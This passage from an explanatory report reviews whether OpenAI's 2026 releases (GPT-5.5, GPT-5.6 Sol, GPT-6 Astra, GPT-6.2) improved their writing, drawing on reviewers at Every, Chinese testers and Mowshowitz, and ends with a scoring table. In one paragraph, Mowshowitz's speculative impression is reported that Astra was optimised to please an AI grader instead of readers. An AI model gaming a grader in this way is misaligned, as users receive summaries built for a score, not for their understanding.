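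Every's staff nevertheless preferred Sol to Opus 4.8 for daily writing by a wide margin. Sol answered quickly, followed directions well and made good use of style guides and samples. Parrott gave both models the same assignment and sources for her column. Sol's draft was much closer to her voice, while Opus wrote dense paragraphs that she found hard to read. Her colleague Austin Tedesco called Sol "a whatever writer" when it had no guidance, but with templates and company context it wrote marketing copy that he could send after minimal edits.

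Parrott's own review took 24 drafts and six to eight hours of work with Sol. A professional editor can get a good article that way, but someone who asks for a letter to their landlord will probably send the first or second draft. Sol's performance without help is therefore a better guide to what most people got. That guide is still uncertain, because OpenAI later noted that the version of Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differed slightly from the one in its work and coding products.

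In July 2026, users also found ChatGPT refusing to imitate named authors. This is a policy change and isn't evidence of how well the model can write, but naming an author is a quick way to avoid a chatbot's default voice. Writers who can't do that have to describe the style or supply samples. If researchers repeated Chakrabarty's experiment in ChatGPT with the same 50 authors, refusals could also lower the model's results even if its prose had improved.

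### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised clear, well-structured documents that match the user's writing style. It said it had trained the model to include only the context that matters, which should help with the kind of mistake Shumer had reported.

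Two customers whom OpenAI chose to quote in the post praised the model's communication. Silas Alberti of the coding company Cognition found its reports "clearer and more concise", and John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said developers could follow it more easily when it worked on code. OpenAI's results tables again include no score for prose, though they include an internal one for design, which also depends on taste.

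Astra impressed Every's reviewers. It wrote the first draft of their review in one attempt, and Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, who knows Parrott's work well, thought she had written it. That is a much better unaided result than Sol's, but Shipper was judging a single draft. Parrott also routinely writes with AI and teaches a system for doing so, so her published style may be easier for a model to match than that of someone who writes without AI. The reviewers also complained that Astra tended to add copy the task didn't need, despite what OpenAI had said about leaving out unnecessary material.

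### GPT-6.2 Astra and Altman's second admission

The complaints were much louder in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Early testers said the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too soon and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). Only the last complaint is about writing. Theo Browne's baffling question about video files had the same fault, which is serious in a model that works alone for hours because the summary may be all the user reads.

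Testers in China had similar reservations. In *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (2026), the technology site ifanr found the model outstanding at 3D modelling, games and web design but still weak at writing and communication. The blogger 数字生命卡兹克 tested it on release day and was a little disappointed. In *深度实测GPT-6.2 Astra，OpenAI在偏科的道路上越走越远了* (2026), he rated its code review highly and its communication and taste poorly. In the title, he accuses OpenAI of becoming ever more lopsided, using a word (偏科) for pupils who do well in some subjects and neglect others. Ben Hylak had made much the same complaint to Altman in January.

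Other judgments were kinder. A second reviewer at ifanr thought the model had been treated a bit unfairly, in *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026). The testers in Keverenge's report praised Astra for spotting problems that other models missed and for finding unconventional solutions. That praise is for its thinking, so it doesn't contradict the complaints about how it explained itself.

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. He may be right about the earliest reviews, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, still found the feedback mostly negative ten days after the release. Sottiaux also said OpenAI still had to improve the models' creative taste and ease of use.

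Mowshowitz thought Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. He also had the impression that it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If so, that might help explain the summaries. A grader with the full record of a task can follow a summary full of file names and internal labels, but someone who has been away for two hours can't. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't described how it graded the summaries.

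Altman's post announcing the models, which Mowshowitz quotes, included another admission. He wrote that they were very smart but that OpenAI still had to make them "nice to work with", and that it would prioritise this in its next releases. He also called their intelligence extraordinary, "even if it takes a little extra work".

Being nice to work with is a broader goal than writing well, but it includes communicating clearly during a task, which Altman had called for at the town hall. Ten months later, testers were complaining that OpenAI's best model didn't do so. But his language about priorities had become firmer, since in January he had only hoped that the writing would improve.

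### Claude and Gemini over the same months

Anthropic's models don't seem to have declined as OpenAI's did. Opus 4.8 came first in Every's writing tests before GPT-5.6 came out, and Graphite found that the vocabulary of Claude models was moving closer to human writing while that of GPT models moved away. If Anthropic's and Google's models had declined in the same way, the cause would probably be something all three companies do, and OpenAI's priorities would matter less. According to Kate Lee, Every's editor-in-chief, its staff were split in September between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Parrott compared the two and noted that the one that is harder to steer might write the stronger draft.

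Claude's prose had its own problems, such as the dense paragraphs that Opus 4.8 wrote for Parrott's column. In July, one of Every's reviewers wondered whether AI writing had reached a plateau, since no leading model could reliably write at a human level. But a plateau would not explain why GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5.

There is less evidence about Google. Surge AI's professional writers ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first in the spring of 2026, well ahead of GPT-5.2. A company could therefore compete on code and mathematics that year and still please expert readers. But one high rating doesn't show whether Gemini's writing was getting better or worse.

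### Scoring the promise

Altman set no test, so whether later models write better depends on the standard used. The lowest standard is writing more clearly than GPT-5.2, and the one Altman named is writing much better than GPT-4.5. Another reasonable standard is that an improvement should last across releases, because ChatGPT's users get whatever OpenAI releases next.

| Model | Clearer than GPT-5.2 | Better than GPT-4.5 | Lasting |
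|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Less preachy, but not shown to be clearer | No evidence | Not shown |
| GPT-5.4 | Better office work, little evidence on prose | No evidence | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes for the ordinary version, no for Pro | Perhaps level | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | With good guidance, probably; alone, doubtful | No evidence | No |

GPT-5.5 comes closest. It meets the first standard according to Every's reviewers, who had used both models, but nobody has shown that it meets the second. Altman had also said "much better", and those reviewers should have easily recognised a model that was much better than GPT-4.5.

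The improvement didn't last either. Eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI released a flagship whose unaided prose was the hardest to read of the six models Every tested. GPT-6 Astra then seemed to write well, but two months later GPT-6.2 Astra confused its testers. The promise about GPT-5.x didn't strictly cover the GPT-6 models, but OpenAI had said in March that it wanted updates to keep ChatGPT's personality consistent and feel like upgrades. People who used ChatGPT to write still couldn't be sure that a new release would write better than the last.
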